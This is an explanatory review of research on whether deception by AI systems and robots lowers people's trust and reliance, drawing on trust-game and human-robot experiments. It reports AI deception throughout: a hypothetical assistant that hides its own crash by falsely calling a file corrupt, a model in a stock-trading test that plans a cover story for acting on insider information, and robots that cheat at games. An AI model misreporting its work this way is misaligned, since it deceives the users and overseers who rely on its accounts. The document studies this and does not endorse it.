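# Whether Deception by AI Reduces Users' Trust and Later Reliance

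## What it means for a machine's lie to reduce trust

People often cannot check what an AI system tells them and must decide how much to believe. Sometimes the system deceives them. Researchers in psychology, robotics and computer science have studied whether people trust a machine less after it lies to them, and whether they then rely on it less.

For example, someone uploads a spreadsheet and asks an AI assistant for the year's total expenses. The file is fine, but the assistant's code for opening it crashes. The assistant then writes that the file was corrupt and asks for a new copy.

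The user now has two grievances, a missing total and a false story about why it is missing. If they stop using the assistant the following week, either could be the reason. An honest "I couldn't open this" might have had the same effect. To measure the effect of the lie itself, a researcher has to compare the lying assistant with one that fails in the same way and admits it.

### Lies, errors and blame deflection

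Deception means purposely causing someone to hold a false belief. A machine's purpose can come from its design, an instruction, or a strategy it learned. A lie is a false statement made to deceive, whether or not it succeeds. An error is a false statement made without that purpose. If the assistant's software had misread the spreadsheet and wrongly flagged it as damaged, the same message would have been an error. A machine deflects blame when it denies its own fault or falsely claims that someone or something else caused a failure. The assistant deflected blame by lying when it said the file was corrupt.

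The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out the traditional definition of lying, in which a person tells someone else something they believe to be false, intending the other person to believe it. Someone who sincerely passes on a falsehood is not lying. A lie is still a lie if nobody believes it, whereas deception has to succeed. A user who immediately sees through the corrupt-file story has been lied to but not deceived. This makes the effect on trust awkward to study, because a lie that works gives the user no reason to trust the machine less.

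Deception does not need a false statement either. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She truthfully answers that Valentino has been ill for two weeks, but leaves out that she went on a date with him the night before. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, warn that AI assistants can similarly steer a user's decision by choosing which true facts to disclose.

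### Whether a machine can intend to deceive

The main difficulty is whether a machine can deceive "on purpose". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) says it is highly controversial whether even the most advanced models have the beliefs, goals and intentions that traditional definitions of lying require. Sætra (2021), in *Social robot deception and the culture of trust*, argues that a robot cannot deceive, though people can use it to deceive, and that a human maker, seller or owner is always responsible for what it does.

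Other researchers do apply the word to machines. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines deception by a language model as a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) offers a pragmatic test for belief, in which a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as an agent with that belief predicts what it does. The test is harder to apply to language models than to people or animals, because a change of context easily changes what a model appears to believe, and models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

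*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) recounts an experiment that shows how hard it is to tell whether a model intends to deceive. Researchers had a model manage a fictional stock portfolio, put it under pressure from a manager to perform, and gave it an insider tip. When the model later had to report to the manager, its written reasoning sometimes contained lines such as "I can't admit to acting on insider information", followed by a plan for a cover story. This looks like intent to deceive, but the model could also have been continuing a story about a dishonest trader.

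One way around the problem is to drop the requirement of intention. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, argue that a robot can deceive whether or not anyone intended it, and that the focus should be on the person's false belief. Many philosophers reject deception without intention, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes an in-between case that fits language models fairly well. Michael has no belief about whether a bridge is safe, but he convinces Gertrude that it is, and it is actually dangerous. On one revised definition he has deceived her, because he intentionally led her to believe something false that he did not believe. An assistant that writes "the file was corrupt" because that is a plausible thing to write after a failure, with no internal record of whether it was, is in something like Michael's position.

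Much of this does not have to be settled to understand the effect on trust, because users cannot see inside the model. They see a false statement and form a view of why the assistant made it, and their trust depends on that view. They will react to a cover-up if they conclude that the assistant hid its failure, and to a fault if they think of it as a faulty calculator, whether or not the model intended to deceive them.

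The user may also attribute the intent to a person or company rather than the machine. In *Robot Betrayal*, Danaher suggests asking whose motives a robot's signals really serve. He calls this the Cyrano de Bergerac question, after the play in which one man woos a woman through another. A user who decides that the company built its assistant to hide failures may blame the company more than the software.

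### What the deception is about

Danaher counts a robot's signal as deceptive when it violates the expectations people normally attach to such a signal and does so for some ulterior end, whether the robot's own or a third party's. He then sorts robot deception by its content:

- External state deception concerns the world outside the robot. His example is a diagnostic robot that misleads a patient about their health to tempt them into unnecessary treatment.
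- Hidden state deception conceals a capacity or state that the robot does have, as when a robot turns its eyes away from someone while a concealed camera keeps recording.
- Superficial state deception suggests a capacity or state that the robot lacks. A robot that acts sad when it delivers bad news, with nothing like sadness inside it, would be a case.

Of the three types, Danaher considers hiding a state the gravest and calls it betrayal. He thinks displaying a state the robot lacks is mostly not deception, since outward behaviour is the best evidence anyone has of another's inner states, human or machine. Sætra objects that the two types overlap, because a robot that fakes empathy also conceals its lack of empathy. Esposito, Rossi and Rossi agree with Sætra in *Deception in HRI and its Implications*, a review of experiments on human-robot interaction (HRI), and merge the two into one category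 of deception about the robot's own states. Survey researchers have since asked ordinary people to judge Danaher's three types.

The corrupt-file story fits both categories. It makes a claim about the outside world, which the user can test by opening the file. It also hides the fact that the assistant's own code crashed, which the user has no comparable way to check.

### Trust and reliance

The most widely used definition of trust comes from research on workplaces. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, based on the expectation that the party will do something important to the person trusting it, whether or not that person can monitor or control it. They had in mind parties that seem to act of their own will, and note that a farmer who plants crops takes a risk on the rain but does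 not trust the weather. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See extended the idea to machines, defining trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something.

Reliance is behavior, such as following advice, delegating a task, handing over money, or leaving an answer unchecked. Researchers usually measure trust with rating scales and reliance by observing people's choices, for example in a trust game. In this game, one player can give money to another, who receives a multiple of that amount and decides how much to return.

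Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. Mayer and colleagues propose that people take the risk of relying on someone when their trust exceeds the risk they perceive, and otherwise hold back. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user's trust in the assistant is 8 and the perceived risk is 3. If a lie lowers trust to 5, the user still relies on the assistant. Had the perceived risk been 6, the same lie would have ended the reliance. Reliance can also end without a lie, if trust stays at 5 while the perceived risk rises from 3 to 6, perhaps because the spreadsheet is now going to a tax inspector.

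Trust and reliance can diverge for other reasons. People cooperate with colleagues they distrust when they have no alternative, or when a powerful manager would punish a betrayal. Lee and See describe operators who trust an automated system and mean to use it but lack the time to switch it on. A study that measures only ratings or only behaviour can therefore miss part of a lie's effect.

In Mayer and colleagues' model, people judge how trustworthy a party is by its ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability means skill in the relevant domain. Benevolence is the belief that the party wants to do good to the person trusting it, apart from any profit to itself. Integrity is the belief that it keeps to principles that person finds acceptable, which includes matching its words with its actions. The three can vary independently, so a user may think an assistant is very good at arithmetic but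 dishonest about its failures.

Breaches of trust can be divided in a similar way. *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) compared competence violations with integrity violations. According to Fuoli et al., people attribute a competence violation to a lack of skill but see an integrity violation as a deliberate abuse of trust for personal gain. How people classify a violation matters because integrity violations do more lasting damage. Kurt Dirks, who worked on the 2004 paper, explains in WashU's *Removing the shadow of suspicion* that people weigh the dishonest act more heavily than any later show of repentance. In the spreadsheet case, the crash is a competence violation, and the cover story is an integrity violation if the user recognises it as one.

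### From the lie to what the user does next

The corrupt-file lie reduces reliance only if the user finds out that the statement was false, takes it for a lie rather than an error, trusts the assistant less as a result, and then acts differently. If each of these four steps happened half the time, one lie in sixteen would change what a user does. The real odds surely vary a great deal from case to case, but if any one step is rare, the lie will rarely reduce reliance.

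For a lie to reduce trust, the user has to notice it, and this may be the step most likely to fail. Sætra points to the theory that people believe what others tell them unless they have good reason not to. A user who believes an assistant's false claim that a file was corrupt will probably make a new copy and never open the old one. They may even think better of the assistant than if it had admitted its failure, because they blame the file rather than the assistant's ability. Users usually need information from outside the conversation to discover that a statement was false. When experimenters tell participants about a lie, the results are therefore weak evidence about users who would never have found out.

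A user who discovers the falsehood still has to decide whether it was a lie, because language models also make many honest errors. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) distinguishes models that mislead because they do not understand that their content is deceptive from models that present false information despite knowing the truth, but the user sees the same output in both cases. A charitable user treats the corrupt-file story as a bug, and the lie then reduces trust only as much as an error would. A suspicious user can also mistake an honest misdiagnosis for a cover-up and trust the assistant less as a result. Context affects the interpretation too. Mayer and colleagues observe that employees stop questioning a manager's integrity once they learn that an apparently inconsistent decision came from higher up.

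Even a lie that the user recognises need not lower trust. Sætra sees no betrayal where nobody expects the truth, as when a market seller names an inflated opening price. Similarly, a user who already assumes that chatbots make things up has little trust to lose. Sætra also cites research in which lies told for the listener's benefit increased trust and cooperation in certain games. Esposito and colleagues found 16 studies that measured how robot deception affected the people it was aimed at. The results ranged from reduced trust to better engagement and performance, which suggests that deception does not always reduce trust, at least for robots.

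The last step, from lower trust to different behaviour, depends on the threshold and on the user's alternatives. A user with a deadline in an hour and no other tool will upload the file again. The change can also be easy to overlook. A user who keeps the assistant but now checks every total by hand relies on it much less, but login counts would not reflect the change.

### Trust in one system, trust in AI, and the right amount of either

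A lie can reduce trust in one thing an assistant does, in the assistant as a whole, or in AI generally. Mayer and colleagues define trust as directed at a particular party, and distinguish it from a person's general readiness to trust others. Even trust in one party varies by task. Sætra gives the example of someone who always tells their partner that an outfit looks good. The partner still trusts them in general but stops relying on their opinion of outfits. The spreadsheet user might keep trusting the assistant's arithmetic but stop believing its explanations of its own failures. Or they might switch to a rival's assistant, or give up on AI and add up the figures by hand. Only giving up on AI suggests that they have lost trust in AI generally. Sætra worries that deception by robots could also reduce trust between people, though he presents this as an argument that needs testing.

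Less reliance is not necessarily a bad result. Mirsky and colleagues write that designing for trust should aim for appropriate reliance, not maximum acceptance. Calibration describes how closely a person's reliance follows the system's actual reliability; Lee and See use the term for the match between trust and capability. Their examples show the harm that too much or too little trust can do. When an automated navigation system malfunctioned on the cruise ship Royal Majesty, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and undermined their potential benefits.

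If an assistant falsely claims that files were corrupt as an excuse, its user should rely on it less than before, at least when it reports on its own work. A user who discovers the lie and starts checking those reports has better calibrated trust. One who carries on as before trusts the assistant too much, and one who also rejects its correct totals has overcorrected.

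## How trust games isolate the effect of a lie

In a trust game, researchers control what the partner does and says, so they can compare a partner who lies with one who behaves the same way without lying. The amount of money participants hand over shows how willing they are to rely on that partner.

### The investment game

Most trust games descend from the investment game of Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995), in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*. A sender starts with an endowment E and passes some part of it, x, to a receiver. The experimenter triples this amount, and the receiver returns any sum y between nothing and 3x. The sender ends with

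E − x + y

A sender who starts with $10, passes $5 and gets $7 back ends with $12. If the receiver keeps everything, the sender ends with $5. Passing money always makes the pair richer, but the sender gains only if the receiver returns more than a third of the tripled sum.

A selfish receiver returns nothing, so a sender who expects selfishness should pass nothing. Berg and colleagues had each pair play once, anonymously, so that nobody could build a reputation, make a contract or threaten to punish the other. EconPort's summary of the experiment, *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, reports that 30 of the 32 senders passed something anyway. On average, senders passed $5.16 of their $10 and got back about 50 cents less than that.

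Since passing money did not earn senders a profit on average, they probably had other reasons for doing it besides expected profit. Ashraf et al. (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, point out that people who saw the game purely as an investment would keep making bad investments, and suggest that some pass money out of kindness. Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer, in *Trust versus Rationality*, argue that a social norm also drives trust. The amount passed is therefore an imperfect measure of what a sender expects from the receiver. This matters less in a comparison of two groups, because both contain kind people and people who follow norms. It still matters if a lie makes people less kind to the liar without changing what they expect to get back.

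### A partner who breaks two promises

The clearest test of a lie in such a game involves only people. In *Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006), 262 participants, nearly all aged 19 to 22, played seven rounds with what they believed was the same human partner. In each round, the participant had $6 and could take it, which ended the round, or pass it to the partner. If passed, the money grew to $18 and the partner chose how much to return. Participants could also take $3 and leave the partner $3, but few did.

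The partner was really a script that returned nothing in rounds 1 and 2 and $9 in every later round. After each round, participants learned what the partner had returned or would have returned, so even those who kept their money saw the same behaviour as everyone else.

The groups differed only in the messages they received. Half the participants received a handwritten note before round 1 that read "If you pass to me I'll return $12 to you", and another before round 2 that promised to "really return $12 this time". The other half received a sheet on which the partner had ticked a box declining to send a message. Before round 3, the partner sent an apology, a promise to return $9 in every round from then on, both, or nothing. This made eight groups of 30 to 39 people.

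The lies at first made participants more likely to pass. Among participants who received no message before round 3, those whose partner lied passed about 71% of the time in the first two rounds, compared with about 45% for those whose partner stayed silent. The published earnings imply these rates, because a round earns the pair $18 if the participant passes and $6 if not. In round 2 the lie raised passing by an estimated 35 percentage points, even though the partner had already broken one promise.

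In round 3 the two groups passed about equally often. As the partner kept returning $9, the participants who had heard no lies started passing again much faster, and by round 6 the gap was 36 percentage points. Schweitzer and colleagues fitted a curve to each group's recovery, projected it beyond the end of the game, and estimated that the lies cut the long-run probability of passing by 0.37. Their projected earnings imply probabilities of about 0.89 without the lies and 0.52 with them.

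The 0.37 is a projection from two groups of about 30 people each, with a standard error of 0.17, so the true figure could plausibly be between almost nothing and about 0.7. The round 6 gap is much more certain because people actually played that round. The experiment is good evidence that the lies slowed recovery over four rounds of good behaviour, but weaker evidence for the paper's claim that trust "never fully recovers".

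The lies also made the partner's later promise less effective. The promise before round 3 raised passing in that round by 58 points when the partner had not lied, but by only about 7 after the lies. Even when the partner had not lied, the promise had no lasting benefit, because participants who saw a run of $9 returns came to trust the partner as much without it. The apology made no reliable difference in either case, but it never mentioned the lies. People may also respond differently to apologies from machines.

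Lying would have earned a partner less overall. Averaged across all the message conditions, a partner who lied would have earned $12.10 per round in the first two rounds, compared with $8.53 for one who did not. In rounds 3 to 6, the liar would have earned $3.95 per round, compared with $6.48 for the other partner.

The design only partly isolates the effect of the lie, because everyone saw the same actions but did not suffer the same losses. The false promises persuaded more people to pass, so more people in that group handed over $6 and got nothing back, while many in the other group only learned what would have happened. Some of the later caution could come from losing money rather than from the dishonesty. Schweitzer and colleagues did not vary how often people lost money, so they could not separate the two effects.

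The experiment also compares a lie with silence. It doesn't show how participants would have treated a partner who honestly announced "I'm going to keep it all." In the spreadsheet case, the equivalent of the silent partner is an assistant that fails to produce a total and gives no reason.

### Lies that help the listener

In Schweitzer and colleagues' study, the partner lied to take money. Levine and Schweitzer (2015), in *Prosocial lies*, argued that earlier research had mostly studied such lies and had therefore confused the effect of dishonesty with that of selfishness. To separate the two, they studied lies that were not selfish.

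In their coin game, one player sees a coin land on heads and tells a second player how it landed. The second player, who has no other information, guesses the side, and the guess determines what both players earn. In one version, a correct guess pays the first player $2 and the second nothing, while a wrong guess pays the first player $1.75 and the second $1. A first player who falsely reports tails gives up 25 cents so that the second can earn a dollar.

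Levine and Schweitzer had 121 people play as the guesser, told them what the first player had known and done, and then had them play a trust game with that player. Of those whose partner had lied to help them, 56% passed their money, compared with 32% of those whose partner had told the truth and left them with nothing. Returning a favour does not fully explain this gap, because people who had only watched the first player deal with somebody else showed a similar one, 39% against 21%.

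That comparison sets a generous liar against a selfish truth-teller, so it mixes up honesty and motive just as the earlier research did, but in the opposite direction. Another experiment separated them. Levine and Schweitzer changed the payments so that some first players lied selfishly and others told the truth at their own expense, and 312 people then played a trust game with a player whose choice they had seen. The lie itself made almost no difference to passing:

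| What the partner had done | Passed money after a truth | Passed money after a lie |
|---|---|---|
| Acted selfishly | 26% | 24% |
| Acted generously | 47% | 48% |

Lying had no clear effect on passing, but participants rated their trust in the liars lower, at 3.05 on a seven-point scale against 3.46 for the truth-tellers. A follow-up with 974 people also found no clear effect on passing. Participants gave selfish liars lower trust ratings than selfish truth-tellers (1.73 against 2.18), but rated generous liars and generous truth-tellers about the same.

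These results do not overturn the earlier one. In these two experiments, Levine and Schweitzer's participants watched someone lie to another person in a different game, then made a single decision. In the 2006 experiment, the deceived participants decided repeatedly whether to trust the partner who had lied to them, in the same game the lie was about. Both groups in that experiment saw their partner keep all the money twice, so selfish behaviour alone cannot explain the gap between them. A partner who promises $12 and then returns nothing clearly understands the game, so the lie may have damaged trust by ruling out misunderstanding as an innocent explanation.

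### Trusting someone's kindness and trusting their word

Passing money depends mostly on whether the sender thinks the receiver will treat them well, which is close to what Mayer and colleagues call benevolence, while believing a statement depends more on integrity. Levine and Schweitzer invented the Rely-or-Verify game to measure trust based on integrity.

In this game, the first player claims that the amount of money in a jar is odd, or that it is even. The second player either relies on the claim or verifies it. Relying on a true claim earns the second player $1.50, and relying on a false one earns nothing. Verifying earns $1 either way, so relying earns more on average only when the claim has more than a two-thirds chance of being true. The first player has a reason to lie, because a false claim earns them $1.50 if the second player relies on it. If the second player verifies it, the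 first player earns nothing.

Levine and Schweitzer told 457 people about a partner's choices in four rounds of the coin game. The partner had either lied every time, which helped the guesser, or told the truth every time, which hurt the guesser. Participants then played one of two games with this partner. In the trust game, 57% passed money to the kind liar and 40% to the truth-teller. But in Rely-or-Verify, 37% relied on the kind liar's claim and 57% relied on the truth-teller's. In an earlier pilot, 31% had relied on a partner they knew nothing about, so participants relied on the kind liar about as often as on a stranger, and on the truth-teller much more often.

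Rely-or-Verify is probably closer to everyday use of an AI assistant, because people often have to decide whether to check what an assistant wrote but seldom worry that it will keep their money. If the result carries over to machines, an assistant that tells comforting lies about someone's essay could seem well-meaning and still make its user check its other claims more often. Measuring only passing in a trust game would not detect this effect.

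### How a lie could change a belief, round by round

A small calculation shows why it matters whether someone interprets a false statement as an error or a lie. It follows the account of trust in *Outcomes and expectations in dilemmas of trust*, in which people weigh each possible outcome by how likely they think it is. The payoffs come from Schweitzer and colleagues' game, and the other numbers are invented.

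Suppose a player can keep $6 or pass it. An honest partner always returns $9. A dishonest partner returns $9 half the time and otherwise nothing, or $4.50 on average. If h is the probability that the partner is honest, passing brings in

9h + 4.5(1 − h) = 4.5(1 + h)

This is more than $6 when h is greater than 1/3, so the player should pass if the odds that the partner is honest are better than 1 to 2, or 0.5.

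The player starts out fairly trusting, with odds of 9 to 1 that the partner is honest. Then the partner says something that turns out to be false, perhaps about how much they returned to a previous player. The player should now lower the odds by multiplying them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that an honest partner would make such a statement divided by the probability that a dishonest one would.

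If the statement looks like a probable error, honest partners might make it a tenth as often as dishonest ones. The odds that the partner is honest then fall from 9 to 0.9. The player has lost a lot of confidence and now thinks the partner is slightly more likely to be dishonest than honest, but still passes.

If the statement looks like a lie, the ratio might be a hundredth. The odds fall to 0.09, and the player keeps the money.

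Good behaviour then raises the odds again. An honest partner is certain to return $9 and a dishonest one does so half the time, so each time the player sees the partner return $9, the odds double:

| Odds that the partner is honest | After the false statement | After 1 kept round | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read as a probable error | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 7.2 | 14.4 |
| Read as a lie | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 1.44 |

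After the lie, the player needs to see three kept rounds before passing is profitable again. The odds return to their original 9 after four kept rounds if the player took the statement for an error, and after seven if they took it for a lie.

In this example, the error would show up in ratings but not in behaviour.

The calculation predicts that trust recovers late but completely, because repeated doubling eventually overcomes any starting point. Real participants recovered less. By the time they decided in round 6 of the 2006 experiment, they had seen three kept rounds, enough for the player in the example to start passing again, but the group whose partner had lied was still 36 points behind.

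The players may have read the broken promises more harshly. With the same starting odds, a likelihood ratio below about 1 in 144 would keep a player from passing in round 6. They may also have suspected that the partner was behaving well only to cheat them at the end, in which case a $9 return would be weak evidence of honesty. If Dunning and colleagues are right that a norm drives trust, people might feel that they no longer owe trust to someone who has lied to them, whatever they expect to get back. Or trust may have been recovering fully, but too slowly for the game to show it. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, which lead to different predictions about AI. People who were only updating their beliefs would eventually return to an AI system that had stopped lying, while those who felt released from a norm might not.

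### What money means to a machine

When the receiver is a machine, a participant may wonder why it would want the money. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) describes a survey in which 299 people rated how much machines need or desire money at 26 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 83 for humans. They gave a 65 to the statement that machines behave as if they desire money when someone has programmed them to.

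Researchers often don't tell participants what happens to the machine's earnings. Von Schenk and colleagues reviewed the instructions for 160 experiments on cooperation between people and machines and found no explanation in 132 of them. In 14, participants were told that the machine earned the money, and in five that nobody did. In the other nine, the money went to a human, who in two cases was the programmer.

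An experiment with 1,198 people tested whether generosity towards a machine depends on who receives its earnings. Participants repeatedly chose between an option that favoured themselves and one that was better for their partner. They chose the generous option 30% of the time with a human partner and about 24% of the time with a machine whose earnings went to a person. The rate was 13% when the machine kept the earnings and 9% when nobody received them. Participants who knew nothing about the earnings chose the generous option 14% of the time, close to the rate when the machine kept them.

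These choices measure generosity rather than trust, but generosity is one of the reasons people pass money. A comparison between a lying person and a lying machine can therefore mislead if a human gets the money in one case and nobody does in the other. It is safer to compare a lying machine with an honest one and tell participants the same thing about what happens to the earnings in both cases. Using a machine with no human behind it also reduces the part kindness plays in the decision, so the amount passed may be a better measure of what people expect to get back.

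Instructions can also influence expectations. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement* (2025) describes a one-shot investment game in which people could send up to 100 points to an AI system. The researchers told them that how the AI made decisions was unknown and that it was motivated to maximise its own points. Anyone who takes that literally expects to get nothing back. A lie from such a system would surprise people less than a lie from one they think of as an assistant.

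People may also trust the other player less from the start when they know it is a machine. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) reports that Dvorak et al. told participants in several two-player games that the other player was GPT, OpenAI's language model, and found less cooperation and trust in every game. An experiment can separate the effect of the label from that of the behaviour by giving the same behaviour both labels. *Trust Miscalibration Is Sometimes Necessary* describes an experiment in which 44 people played with the same three scripted partners. Half the participants thought the partners were people, and half thought they were computers. Adding a lie to the script for half of each group would show whether people react differently to a machine's lie than to a person's.

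### Promises from a robot

*Promises and trust in human–robot interaction* (Cominelli, Feri and colleagues, 2021) came close to testing the first half of this process, in which a machine's words persuade someone to trust it. In Pisa, 162 participants each played a game once with one of three partners: a robot called FACE that looked like a woman, a glowing box that spoke with the same recorded voice, or the actress who had recorded it. The actress wore the robot's hair and clothes and kept her face still.

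Participants could opt out, which gave both players €5, or stay in and let the partner decide. If the partner chose to roll a die, the participant had a 5/6 chance of getting €12 and otherwise got nothing, while the partner got €10. If the partner chose not to roll, the participant got nothing and the partner got €14. A roll was worth €10 on average to the participant, so staying in had a higher expected payoff than opting out if the partner was more than 50% likely to roll.

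Before the participant chose, the partner either promised to roll or said something that committed it to nothing, such as "Good luck!" The promise made no significant difference with any of the three partners:

| Partner | Stayed in after a message without a promise | Stayed in after a promise |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robot | 76% | 84% |
| Talking box | 74% | 79% |
| Actress | 54% | 68% |

Cominelli and colleagues found a difference when they divided participants by how human each participant thought the partner was. Among those who rated the robot as highly human, all 10 who heard a promise stayed in, compared with 11 of the 13 who heard none. The equivalent figures for the actress were 86% and 53%. There was no such effect with the box.

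Cominelli and colleagues explain this with a cost of lying. A partner gains €4 by breaking a promise, so they will keep it only if lying would bother them more than giving up the €4. A participant who thinks lying would bother the partner that much has reason to believe the promise, and participants may be more likely to think this of a partner that seems human. The explanation is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. The robot comparison involves 23 people, one of the two statistical tests found only a weak effect, and participants rated how human the partner seemed after the game, so their decisions could have influenced their ratings.

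The experiment also did not test what happens after a machine breaks a promise. Participants played once, and the robot's choice was unrelated to what it had promised. It depended on a simulated mood, which changed with how people behaved in front of the robot. Cominelli and colleagues suggest using repeated games to compare betrayal by a human, a humanoid and a computer.

Their game would suit such a study because a bad result does not prove a betrayal. A participant who gets nothing may have met a partner who broke a promise, or one who kept it and rolled a 1. A partner who rolls leaves the participant with nothing one time in six, and a partner who does not roll always does, so getting nothing multiplies the odds that the partner kept the promise by 1/6. Users of AI systems often face a similar uncertainty, because a wrong answer could be a lie or an honest mistake.

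### Advice, compliance and delegation

Many experiments on machines use no money transfers and study behavior closer to ordinary use. In an advice-taking task, people make an estimate, see the machine's advice, and give a final answer. Someone who first guesses 150, sees advice of 170, and settles on 160 has moved halfway toward the advice, so their weight on the advice is 0.5. This task suits experiments in which a language model gives false advice over many rounds, because the weight can change after each piece of feedback.

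Compliance is whether a person follows a machine's instructions or requests, and delegation is whether they hand over a decision or task entirely. Researchers can also record whether people pay to check an answer, as in Rely-or-Verify.

None of these measures captures trust alone. People can follow a robot's instructions out of politeness, or because they think the experimenter wants them to. They may delegate to a machine they consider dishonest if it is much better at the task than they are. Collins (2026), in *The AI behind the curtain*, notes that economists often use prediction tasks in which a statistical model easily outperforms people, so the best policy is to hand over the decision. In a task like that, a lie might seriously damage trust but have little effect on reliance. The task needs to give people a real alternative to the machine.

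An advice-taking task isolates the effect of a lie only if two machines give advice that is wrong equally often and by the same amount, and participants learn that only one of the machines had the correct answer.

### Common faults in the design

The most serious design fault is to leave out a condition in which the system fails and admits it. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) treats reliance on an AI system's recommendation as an investment, and counts it as a betrayal whether the system fails, hallucinates (presents invented material as fact) or misleads. This is reasonable for measuring trust in general, but it cannot show how much a lie adds to the effect of a failure. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of people keep using an assistant that works, 55% keep using one that fails and admits it, and 45% keep using one that fails and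 falsely blames the file. Comparing only the first and last would put the effect of the lie at 35 percentage points, while comparing the two failures would put it at 10. Similarly, a robot that breaks something and falsely denies fault should be compared with one that breaks the same thing and admits it. A third robot that breaks it and says nothing would also be useful, because an admission may win some trust of its own, which would make the lie look more harmful than it is.

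Some experiments collect trust ratings but do not observe behaviour. Relying on ratings alone would have done little harm in the 2006 experiment, where only 24 of the 262 participants ever gave a higher trust rating in a round when they took the money than in one when they passed it. It would have been misleading in Levine and Schweitzer's experiment with selfish and generous players, where lying lowered ratings but left passing unchanged. Other studies record choices that have no consequences. *Trust Toward Robots and Artificial Intelligence* describes a trust game in which people said how much of an imaginary $1,000 they would give to an opponent who never made a move. People may act differently with their own money.

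A one-round game can show how people treat a partner they already know has lied, but it cannot show how trust recovers. It also cannot show how a lie brings an initial gain and then a loss, which was the main pattern in the 2006 experiment. Repeated games have a different drawback, because people may pass money to keep a profitable relationship going. Passing fell sharply when Schweitzer and colleagues announced the last round, even though the partner had returned $9 every time since round 3.

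Participants may also expect a trick. Experimental economists have an informal ban on lying to participants, partly because suspicious people behave differently. Collins says there is no such norm in psychology or in research on human-computer interaction, where the "AI" is often a set of prepared responses. In one experiment he describes, researchers told participants that a model was 85% accurate, then altered some of its predictions so that it was right only 58% of the time in the main task. Many participants come from online platforms where they take part in study after study, and the explanations they read afterwards teach them to be wary.

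Experiments on lies can themselves involve deceiving participants, as when Schweitzer and colleagues invented the partner. This is a problem because a participant who sees a robot lie may reasonably decide that the experimenter wrote the line, and blame the experimenter rather than the robot. The experiment would then show little loss of trust in the robot, even if the same lie would have caused a large loss at home. Language models now make it easier to use a working AI system, but researchers usually still have to arrange for it to tell a particular lie at a particular moment.

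The last fault is that, in most real situations, someone who does not trust a partner never finds out what that partner would have done. In an experiment summarised by the Association for Psychological Science, Fetchenhauer and Dunning showed people short videos of strangers and had them decide whether to trust each one in an economic game. People underestimated how trustworthy the strangers were. Those who learned whether every stranger was trustworthy became less cynical than those who learned this only about the strangers they had trusted.

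Schweitzer and colleagues avoided this problem by showing every player what the partner would have returned, which they acknowledge made trust easier to recover. Without that information, the player in the worked example who suspects a lie stops passing at odds of 0.09 and never sees the three rounds of returned money that would change their mind. The player who suspects an error keeps passing, sees the partner return the money, and regains full confidence after four rounds. A user who abandons an AI assistant after a lie likewise won't notice if it becomes honest, but one who keeps using it and checks its answers can still find out.

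## Robots that lie, cheat or shift blame

Researchers have programmed robots to cheat, lie and shift blame since at least 2010. Esposito and colleagues reviewed 16 experiments with 2,663 participants in total. One study had 1,565 of them, and three others had 14 each.

The reviewers did not pool the results into a single estimate because the studies measured such different things. Only eight studies measured trust, in seven different ways. Five of the eight found less trust after the deception, including one in which a robot lied about police during a simulated drive. In a sixth, the result depended on whether people met the honest or the deceptive robot first. In the last two, robots claimed to have feelings, tastes or wants they did not have. This made people trust the robot more, or softened the loss of trust when they disagreed with its decisions.

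Those two results are poor evidence that people forgive lies. In one, a robot that encouraged people to exercise said it was excited to work with them, or claimed to share their preferences. Most participants thought the robot was not deceptive, or that its deception was acceptable. Participants who did not feel deceived had no reason to trust it less.

Only two of the eight studies, one with a memory game and one about blame, also measured whether people relied on the robot less after the deception. Esposito and colleagues rate the certainty of the overall evidence as low to moderate.

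### Cheating by word and by gesture

In 2010, Elaine Short, Justin Hart and colleagues had a humanoid robot called Nico play rock-paper-scissors with 73 students. In *CS 309 Autonomous Intelligent Robotics*, Hart describes three versions of the 20-round game. In the first, Nico played fairly. In the second, it declared itself the winner of three rounds it had lost or tied. In the third, it did the same but also changed its hand to the winning shape.

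Students who only heard the robot, Nico, make a false announcement tended to take it for a malfunction. Those who also saw Nico change its hand gesture called it cheating. They used more active verbs to describe Nico, as something that wanted to win and acted on that desire. Both groups heard the same false claim the same number of times. The gesture made an innocent explanation much less likely, because poor vision might cause a robot to misjudge a round but would not explain why it swapped rock for paper.

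A purely verbal lie may therefore easily pass for an error. The corrupt-file story in the spreadsheet example is more like Nico's announcement than its gesture.

The experiment did not measure trust. The cheating robots were more engaging than the fair one, but students rated the games with cheating as less fair and honest. In a follow-up study, *Smart Human, Smarter Robot* (Ullman, Leite and colleagues, 2014), 179 people watched videos of Battleship, a board game in which players try to hit each other's hidden ships. In one video, a player, either a human or a robot, followed the rules. In the other, the same player moved a ship out of the line of fire and called the shot a miss.

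On a seven-point scale, viewers rated the robot's trustworthiness at 5.63 when it played fairly and 2.36 when it cheated. Their rating of the human fell by a similar amount, from 5.38 to 1.88. They rated the robot as slightly more intelligent when it cheated.

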